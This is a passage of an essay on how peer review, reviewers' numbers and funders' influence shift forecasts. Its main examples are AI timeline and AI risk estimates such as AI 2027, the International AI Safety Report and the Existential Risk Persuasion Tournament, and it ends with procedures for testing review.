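Kokotajlo's move from 2027 to 2028 shows how hard it is to attribute a forecast change to a particular argument, even when the forecaster does so himself. In February 2025 he wrote that his main reason was a model by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, but added that it probably convinced him because "my intuitions have been shaped by events like the pretraining slowdown".

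AI 2027 kept its original date after Kokotajlo's median moved later. He has said that the team considered moving the events back about a year, but decided that rewriting would take a lot of time and leave the implications much the same. The scenario included a footnote explaining that 2027 was no longer his median. It was still his most likely single year, but a long tail of later dates put his median after it. Keeping a draft's number to save time has the same effect on the published forecast as anchoring, but doesn't require anybody to believe the number. Newspapers later compared the scenario's 2027 date with the team's new medians and reported a larger change of mind than there had been.

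### Outside forecasters printed beside the authors

The project also published estimates from people who disagreed with its numbers. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates for the supporting paper, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which presents them next to the authors' estimates without averaging the two.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
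|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, using the model | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Superhuman coder, all things considered | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The model starts from the date when AI systems master RE-Bench and adds the months needed to close seven remaining gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without constant feedback. At the 2024 pace of progress, the median estimates for the gaps add up to roughly 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch was more optimistic than Lifland and Jurkovic about only one gap, the length of task an AI can complete. It estimated 18 months for working without feedback, compared with six for Lifland and three for Jurkovic.

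These differences suggest that FutureSearch did not simply copy the authors. But its forecasters filled in the authors' framework, so their estimates likely left out any gap that the framework omitted. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, which gives FutureSearch's side, argues that forecasting inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor. The forecasts in all three columns are later when the forecasters step outside the model, which supports that view.

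### What moved afterwards

On 7 May 2025, five weeks after release, Lifland changed both of his timeline models. One extends a trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. The other is the model of seven gaps. Lifland credits a reader, Peter Johnson, with suggesting or inspiring every change.

| Lifland's model | Median at release | Median after the changes |
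|---|---|---|
| Extending the task-length trend | August 2027 | February 2029 |
| RE-Bench and the remaining gaps | December 2028 | March 2030 |

This is direct evidence, and it breaks the shifts down by cause. The largest cause was a better treatment of diminishing returns to software research, which added 13 months to the first model's forecast and eight to the second's. Changing the projected growth of research staff added four months to the second and nothing to the first. Lifland ran the simulation separately for each change, so the effects do not add up exactly to the total shifts of 18 and 15 months.

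In June 2025 a pseudonymous critic, titotal, published a critique of the models' equations and code. The project paid titotal $500 under a scheme that rewarded readers for finding errors. Lifland conceded several points, including that a graph the team had publicised did not represent a typical run of the model, and withdrew one argument for accelerating progress. He first wrote that the critique would not significantly change the team's overall median, but later edited this to say that it plausibly would. By July his median for AGI had moved from 2031 to 2033, which he attributes to corrections to the model and to evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down.

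The original model also contained a simple mistake in how it interpolated between AI's current effect on research speed and its effect once superhuman coders exist. If AI now multiplies research speed by 1.1 and superhuman coders would multiply it by 8.5, the halfway value should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed the bug in December 2025 and estimated that it shifted the model's median by about nine months.

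Hundreds of people read the draft of AI 2027, but the corrections with the clearest numerical effect came after release. One reason is probably that most reviewers were reading a story, while Johnson and titotal were examining a simulation. The task-length model also relied on a METR report from March 2025, so reviewers had at most a few weeks with it. However, the authors itemised the changes they made in May but not those they made during drafting, so if a reviewer had talked them out of an early date in 2024, the published record would not show it.

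### Corrections and outcomes

Correcting a model does not necessarily bring it closer to the outcome, although in this case it at first seemed to. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. The new model in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because of a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research along the way.

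The forecasts then moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again in August. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

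METR's study of Anthropic prompted that last revision. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that scores on a combined benchmark had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario.

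Readers were right about the bug and about diminishing returns, but the resulting medians were later than the authors now think justified. The original dates may prove more accurate, partly because one error offset others. The November update also received a much lighter review than the scenario. The authors wanted to publish quickly, said their modelling might contain mistakes and invited corrections.

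When several people revise their forecasts in the same week because of the same METR study, their agreement adds little more evidence than one person's revision would. In a footnote reproduced with *Broad Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer on AI timelines says they usually give probabilities close to their own view, before deferring to anyone else, to avoid "deference cascades". The writer concedes that this view isn't fully independent, because it came from talking to many people.

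### The same people on several panels

Reviewers also overlap between reports. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Neel Nanda reviewed Carlsmith's report. Nanda, Carlsmith, Cotra and Shulman are listed as reviewers of the AI 2027 scenario. Cotra also thanks Shulman and Kokotajlo for discussions that changed her forecast. Cotra, Carlsmith and the AI Futures Project are therefore not three independent sources.

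Using the same reviewers for several reports can make the average of the reports' estimates less accurate, but nobody has measured whether that has happened here. The published estimates remain far apart, so any common influence from these reviewers has not produced a consensus. Kokotajlo and Lifland run the same project and share most of their evidence, but in January 2026 their medians still differed by four years.

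### A report that Google DeepMind paid for

Epoch AI published *What will AI look like in 2030?* in September 2025. Google DeepMind, which builds such systems, commissioned the report. Epoch AI disclosed this and said the conclusions were the authors' own. The authors extrapolated existing trends in computing, investment, data and benchmark scores. If the trends held, the largest training clusters in 2030 would cost more than $100 billion and draw gigawatts of electricity. The authors found no bottleneck likely to stop them before then.

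The disclaimer states who is responsible for the conclusions, but readers would need the draft to know whether a comment from the funder changed a figure. Audience anchoring is possible, but its direction is hard to guess. An AI company may welcome a forecast of rapid progress because it suggests the company's investments will pay off, but dislike it because it invites regulation.

The OBR's experience with the Treasury suggests it is more useful to look at the funder's choice of question, which can influence a report without changing any of its numbers. "What happens by 2030 if scaling continues?" will produce a more dramatic answer than "Will scaling continue?", even if the analysis is equally careful. Epoch AI also addressed the second question and published its reasons, so outsiders could check them. The funder's influence on the published figures is still unknown, and we can't infer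 it from the OBR's case.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed to set up the International AI Safety Report, which is chaired by Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each with about a hundred contributing experts. A team of writers drafts the text. About 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominate members of an advisory panel that comments on it, as do other outside reviewers, including people from companies and civil society.

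The chair and the writers have full discretion over the content. Governments choose the advisers, as they nominate authors for the IPCC, but delegates don't have to approve each line. A nominee can argue against a sentence but can't block it.

The report nevertheless gives no probability of its own for the worst outcomes. The 2025 edition described experts as divided on the possibility that people lose control of AI systems. Some thought it implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Readers can't derive an estimate from these descriptions.

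The lack of a single figure probably has more to do with the subject than with government pressure. Governments have far more power over the IPCC's summaries, yet those are full of likelihood terms. Climate scientists can attach a likelihood to warming because they have physical models and a long record of measurements, while estimates of losing control of AI rest mostly on judgement. The writers' task was also to summarise the science for policymakers, and because experts disagreed so widely, any single figure would have been the writers' own forecast rather than a summary.

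A desire to keep a hundred contributors and 30 governments comfortable might have had the same effect. Distinguishing the two explanations would require early drafts in which the writers had included a probability that they later removed. Without a figure, readers also cannot measure how much the level of concern rises or falls in later editions.

### Outside reviews of company risk reports

AI companies have begun to ask outsiders to review their risk assessments. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that misaligned actions by its models could contribute to a later catastrophe. It called this risk "very low, but not completely negligible". METR reviewed the report and published a separate opinion, which agreed with the stated level of risk but disputed parts of the argument for it.

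The review did not change the published level, but readers can't tell how much the underlying estimate moved, because "very low" has no fixed range. A company could raise its estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, and keep the same words. The IPCC's scale would at least show when an estimate crossed one of its boundaries. A reviewer's agreement with the conclusion is also weaker support when the reviewer finds part of the reasoning unconvincing, because the reviewer must then be relying on something else. In METR's case, that may have been its own knowledge of what the models could do.

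Limited access to evidence also constrains outside review. METR's later study of Anthropic shows the difficulty, although it examined the speed of progress rather than a risk report. METR concluded that faster growth in training computation could not explain the acceleration, but 凤凰网 notes that the public version omits the specific evidence for this, so outsiders have to take the judgement on trust. The American rules for equity analysts address the opposite problem, in which a company sees too much of a draft about itself. A company that holds the data and reads the review can influence it in both ways, though nothing published shows that Anthropic used either to change a conclusion.

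### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best evidence on whether exchanging arguments changes forecasts of AI risk comes from an experiment, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. Prizes rewarded good forecasts and persuasive explanations.

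After months of debate, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high. The institute reported "minimal convergence of beliefs", and the disagreement was larger for AI than for any other risk. If both groups had treated each other as equally well informed and met halfway on the log-odds scale, each would have ended at about 1.1%.

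In a smaller follow-up, the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent weeks working through their disagreement about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The report gives median forecasts from before and after the discussion.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical participants | 0.10% | 0.12% |

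On the log-odds scale, the worried group's median moved about 5% of the way toward the sceptics', and the sceptics' median moved about 3% of the way toward the worried group's. Participants in ordinary advice experiments moved 37% of the way toward a neutral advisor. Even these small shifts overstate the effect of the exchange, because many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments heard in the project.

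People who have followed the debate about AI for years already know roughly what the other side thinks and have decided how much weight to give it, so hearing it again should move them very little, and that isn't a sign of stubbornness. In an advice experiment, by contrast, the other person's estimate is new information. Some participants in the tournament may have been anchored on positions they had taken in public, but its results can't be used to separate this from honest disagreement about how to weigh the same arguments. The groups also had different starting points. Someone who starts from how rare extinctions are needs strong evidence to reach 3%, while someone who starts from the arrival of a more capable species does not.

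The tournament is also evidence against the strongest version of the herding worry. Its forecasters did not converge, even though they saw one another's numbers, discussed them for months and knew that their group would be compared with another. But they did not have to sign a joint text, no funder was waiting for an answer, and they had little to lose by keeping their forecasts. An author revising a report under her own name may face all three pressures, so the tournament is better evidence about how much arguments change forecasts than about how much reviewers do.

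Early outcomes have not shown which group was right to keep its view. One of the tournament's shorter-term questions was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

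## Review procedures that protect a forecast, and how to test them

It may take decades to learn whether an author was right to follow her reviewers, but she can arrange the review so that it distorts her forecast less. Six procedures help, and each has a drawback.

| Procedure | Distortion it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers give their own estimates before seeing the draft number | Anchoring on the draft | A second copy of the draft and a second request |
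| Reviewers comment on facts and method separately from the number | Yielding to numbers that come without reasons | A longer form for reviewers |
| The author invites reviewers with differing views | Errors the whole panel shares | Time spent finding and persuading them |
| Reviewers do not see one another's numbers at first | Herding among reviewers | A second round of questions |
| The author publishes the draft number, the reviewers' numbers and the reasons for each change | Herding and audience anchoring by the author | Reviewers may say less |
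| The author logs contact with interested parties | Audience anchoring | Record-keeping |

### Estimates before the draft number

The author can send reviewers a copy without her forecast, ask for their own estimates and only then reveal the number. Suppose a reviewer estimates 4% at first and 7% after learning that her forecast is 10%. The author should combine the 4% with her own estimate, because her 10% influenced the 7%. The difference between the reviewer's two answers also shows roughly how much her forecast influenced the reviewer.

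Authors often reveal their own forecast when they ask for a review. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, found that people asking for numerical advice revealed their own view between 20% and 50% of the time. They did so more often when they wanted to make a good impression, and revealing it did help them make one. But they gained less from averaging their estimates with their advisors', because the advisors' estimates then shared their errors. In *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, Reif and colleagues (2025) argue that thinking hard about a question before asking for advice makes people more likely to reveal their view. An author who has spent a year on a report is therefore a poor choice to write the covering email, and a colleague could send out the drafts instead.

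Seeing a number first sometimes pushes people away from it. In five studies, *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) compared people who made an estimate before receiving advice with people who received the advice first. When the advice was typical of what others thought, those who saw it first more often moved away from it. They also rated it less favourably and searched for further cues. A reasonable draft number could likewise lead reviewers to look for reasons to disagree. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, people who made their own estimate first were more accurate, but both groups did better than people who received no advice. Showing reviewers the number at once is therefore probably better than having no review.

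A possible drawback is that reviewers who commit to a number will cling to it. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked students to estimate the calories in various foods. One group estimated each food and then saw five other people's estimates. A second group saw six estimates but not the name of the food, so they couldn't form their own opinion. The first group's average error was 76 calories and the second group's was 66. Simply averaging the six estimates would have given an error of about 55 calories.

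When the researchers repeated the experiment without asking the first group for an initial estimate, the group's average error was still 76. Knowing the food was enough to make people favour their own view, so asking reviewers to write down a number probably does little extra harm. The result should concern the author more, because she knows the subject best and will be the most tempted to discount everyone else's views. She could decide how much weight to give the reviewers before she opens their replies. Her own estimate may deserve more weight than a student's guess about calories, but she can allow for that when she sets the weights.

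### Reasons before numbers

The author can ask reviewers to put comments on facts and method on one form and their own estimates on another. If she reads the comments and records a revised number before opening the estimates, she can tell how much each changed her forecast.

Minson et al. (2011) found that pairs who had to agree on an estimate through discussion became more accurate than pairs who only exchanged numerical bids, though bids alone also helped. In another of their studies, pairs who asked about the basis of each other's estimates moved further toward those estimates, and improved more in accuracy, than pairs who explained their own. An author who forecasts 10% may therefore learn more by asking a reviewer "why 4%?" than by defending her own figure.

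A form with more detailed instructions will probably not make reviewers better at finding mistakes. Boudreau, in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews 52 randomised experiments in working peer review systems. Training, mentoring and checklists for reviewers had little effect. In one set of trials, journals asked reviewers to check whether papers stated basic facts, such as how the researchers chose the sample size, but the published papers were no more complete. Boudreau suspects that the difficulty of the judgement limits reviewers, rather than a lack of instruction.

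### Who reviews, and what they see of one another

Boudreau also concludes that evaluations depend mostly on who the reviewers are and what they know, so the choice of panel probably affects a forecast more than the design of the form does. The argument for a varied panel is mainly that errors cancel less when they are correlated, but Minson et al. also provide an example. Long-term dance partners who shared an inflated view of their own performance did not improve their estimates of their scores by conferring. An author who picks her own reviewers will tend to pick people who share her errors, so she could ask a known critic to nominate half of the panel.

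Variety helps less if the reviewers can see one another's numbers from the start. *Social Influence among Experts* (Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues) studied the first of the two grant competitions that Lane and colleagues later analysed. Reviewers who were shown invented scores, presented as those of anonymous colleagues, changed their own scores 47% of the time. The most highly cited reviewers changed theirs 24% less often than others, and women changed theirs 13% more often than men. If a panel includes one eminent sceptic and several junior enthusiasts, sharing numbers early will probably favour the sceptic, even if the sceptic is wrong.

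Discussion also seems to add little consistency. Boudreau describes an experiment by Fogelholm and colleagues at the Academy of Finland, in which two panels assessed the same 65 grant proposals. After discussion, the panels' scores differed by at least two points on a six-point scale for 26% of the proposals. When the researchers instead averaged members' scores from before the discussion, the figure was 14%. But averages bunch toward the middle of a scale, which makes large differences rarer, and a measure of agreement that corrects for chance was 0.23 with either method. The discussion therefore took time without making the panels more or less consistent.

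### The Delphi method

The Delphi method, which researchers first developed for long-term forecasting, combines several of these procedures. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, describe the usual steps:

1. A facilitator sends a question to a panel whose members do not know who else is on it.
2. Each member answers alone, often with a reason and a level of confidence.
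3. The facilitator returns a summary, such as the median answer, sometimes with the reasons.
4. Members reconsider and answer again, and the rounds continue until the answers stop changing much.
5. The facilitator combines the last answers, usually giving each member equal weight.

Suppose five reviewers put the chance of a government default at 2%, 4%, 5%, 8% and 20%. The facilitator reports the median, 5%, and explains that the 20% estimate reflects a large foreign loan due in four years. In the second round, the estimates are 3%, 5%, 7%, 10% and 15%, and the median rises to 7%. If the facilitator had sent only the median, the reviewer who knew about the loan might have lowered their estimate, and the others would have had no reason to raise theirs.

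Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, counted the results of earlier comparisons. Delphi panels beat the plain average of people's separate forecasts in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary meetings in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. They did not consistently beat other structured group methods. *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting*, from 1989, likewise found that Delphi and three other techniques all produced better sales forecasts than averaging the members' biased first estimates. A count of wins gives small and careless studies the same weight as good ones, and some were very small. One comparison of panel sizes that Bolger and colleagues cite had only one panel of each size.

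The Delphi method works as intended only if panellists revise their forecasts for good reasons. Bolger and Wright review social psychology research in *Improving the Delphi process* and conclude that anonymity does not remove all pressure toward consensus, and that panellists may treat confidence as a sign of expertise when it reflects only status.

Bolger and colleagues tested how people respond to a majority that gives its reasons. They asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about near-future events, then showed each person between 6 and 18 other answers with reasons. Two thirds of those answers always contradicted the person's own. People changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten, and changes for the better and for the worse roughly balanced. Neither the number of answers shown nor the variety of reasons affected accuracy.

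The lack of improvement counts less against Delphi than it seems to, because everyone saw a majority against them whether they were right or wrong. The majority's view therefore carried no information about the truth, though in a real panel it usually carries some. Participants also gave yes-or-no answers, which can't move partway as probabilities can. The experiment is better evidence that people resist even a large majority that gives reasons than that exchanging reasons is useless.

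Panels of experts are slow and costly to run, and some researchers have tried replacing the experts with language models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) used a Delphi panel of 50 simulated experts, all copies of one OpenAI language model assigned roles such as economist or futurist. The copies probably share most of their errors despite their different roles, so 50 of them may be little more informative than one.

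### Publishing the changes

An author who publishes every change lets readers judge the review for themselves. In the default example, her record might read as follows:

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| 10% to 8% | A reviewer showed that the government had refinanced its foreign debt |
| 8% to 7% | The reviewers' median estimate was 4% |
| 7% to 6% | The finance ministry called the figure alarmist |

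A reader who accepts the first two reasons can use 7%. The author may also drop the third change once she has to write down her reason for it.

The Office for Budget Responsibility's contact log lists who met whom, but not whether the forecast changed. Authors can make such a log more useful by recording their forecasts before and after each conversation with a funder or official. The log would still miss changes they made in advance because they guessed what the funder or official wanted.

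Reviewers who expect their estimates to be published may become guarded. A ministry economist who privately fears a default might write a safe 5%, and the author would lose the panel's most valuable opinion. This risk is serious when a reviewer's job or funding depends on someone with a stake in the forecast. But the author can publish the estimates without names, or let a reviewer comment in confidence and record only that a confidential comment moved the forecast from 8% to 9%. The author can also delay publication, as the Federal Reserve does with its staff forecasts.

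Nearly all the outside reviewers of Carlsmith's report on AI risk agreed to publish, and their estimates varied too widely to suggest much caution. People with more to lose might have declined or given safer answers, so the effect of disclosure on a typical panel is unknown. An organiser could measure this effect by telling a random half of the reviewers that their names will appear beside their estimates.

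### Scoring each stage

Businesses that forecast sales often start with a statistical program, let staff adjust its output and then pass the result to managers. Forecast value added is the change in accuracy at each step. Doherty (2024) explains that it is meant to show which human contributions improve the forecast and which waste effort.

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Staff adjustments to a program's forecasts typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. Downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones, but upward adjustments were more likely to do harm. Staff seemed to respond more to irrelevant cues than to useful information that the program lacked.

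Showing forecasters such scores may improve their habits. Legerstee and Franses (2011), in *Do experts' SKU forecasts improve after feedback?*, followed 21 experts who forecast drug sales for one company, each in a different country. At first, their errors were larger than the forecasting program's by an average of 1.8% of actual sales. After a session that explained the program and showed them their record, the gap fell to 0.2%. That drop was not statistically significant, the follow-up period lasted only three months and there was no control group. The experts still changed the program's forecast more than 98% of the time after the session.

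An author can score draft review the same way if she records her forecasts at each stage. Suppose she forecasts inflation in four countries, then revises after expert reviewers comment and again after officials do.

| Country | Draft | After reviewers | Published | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| B | 4.0% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| C | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
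| D | 5.4% | 5.1% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Average error | 0.8 points | 0.5 points | 0.7 points | |

The reviewers improved the forecasts by 0.3 points, and the officials' comments then made them worse by 0.2. Comparing only the draft with the published numbers would show just the net improvement of 0.1 points. The author lowered all four forecasts after hearing from the officials, which is consistent with audience anchoring, though four revisions would all go the same way by chance one time in eight.

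These scores also mix the effect of review with the effect of any news that arrived in the meantime. The author can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by updating her forecast on the day she opens the comments.

### The missing experiment

A randomised trial would solve that problem. The experiments Boudreau reviews concern papers and grant proposals, whose true quality nobody can observe. Forecasts of events within a year or two are easier to study because their accuracy can be compared once the outcomes are known.

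Each author would write a forecast with its reasoning and register the number with the organisers. The organisers would then randomly assign each draft to no reviewers, to reviewers who see the number, or to reviewers who see the same text without it. All authors, including those without reviewers, would wait the same number of weeks and could then revise and publish. Each author would also confidentially give the organisers the number she really believed, and be paid according to its accuracy.

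| Comparison | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| First and published numbers, in the group without reviewers | The effect of news and second thoughts |
| Authors whose reviewers saw the number, and authors without reviewers | The effect of ordinary review |
| Authors whose reviewers did not see the number, and authors without reviewers | The effect of blind review |
| Reviewers who saw the number, and reviewers who did not | The pull of the draft number |
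| Gap between published and private numbers, with and without reviewers | Shading that review causes |

Reviewers who see the draft number move toward it partly from anchoring and partly from sensible deference, and the outcomes help to separate the two. If these reviewers' estimates were closer to the truth than those of reviewers who didn't see the number, deferring to it was worthwhile. But their estimates could still be less useful to the author, because they would repeat what she already knew. The accuracy of the published forecasts would show whether the gain in the reviewers' accuracy outweighed the loss of new information.

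Reviewers would have to agree to take part before the draw, because some might refuse to review a draft with its number missing. Many would never reply. Stelmakh and colleagues report that reviewers at one machine-learning conference posted a message about only 30% of the papers they had reviewed. The organisers should therefore compare all the drafts in each group, including those that received no comments, because the drafts that attract replies may be unusual.

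A fairly small experiment could detect whether seeing a draft pulls reviewers' estimates toward its forecast. Suppose authors and reviewers are equally accurate, their errors are independent, and seeing the draft moves reviewers' estimates 37% of the way toward the authors'. With one reviewer per draft, about 50 drafts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting an effect on accuracy would take many more. If review cuts the average error by 10%, the same chance requires about 900 drafts in each group. Measuring how much each forecast improves on its first draft could reduce this to about 360, if the sizes of the errors before and after review have a correlation of 0.8. Only a large forecasting website or several institutions working together could supply that many drafts.

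Bolger and colleagues suggest collecting comments once and showing them to people working alone, which requires fewer participants. Comparing panels of five and nine members in the usual way would take 60 panels of each size, or 840 people. Their method would take 120 people, plus up to 60 to write the comments. Organisers could likewise collect one set of reviews and show it to many authors forecasting the same event. This would test how authors respond to comments, but not how they behave toward reviewers they know.

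### Forecasts without outcomes

The trial could not score an estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The outcome is more than forty years away, and a catastrophe might leave nobody to score the forecasts. Even if a hundred authors forecast it, they would all be scored on the same outcome, so those who leaned the right way by luck would look skilled. Shorter-term questions about AI, such as when a system will pass a given test, would resolve in time, but skill at those may not carry over to judging whether humanity would lose control of AI.

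The organisers of an AI risk review could remove the author's probability from half of the copies and see whether the two groups of reviewers give different estimates. They could make this comparison without knowing the outcome of the forecast. One report rarely has enough reviewers for this, but several reports together might. Authors could also give their private numbers in confidence, although nobody could reward them for accuracy.

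Results about accuracy from short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. Authors may yield more to reviewers' disapproval when no early outcome will test their forecasts, so a trial on short-term questions would probably understate how much review shifts estimates of distant risks.
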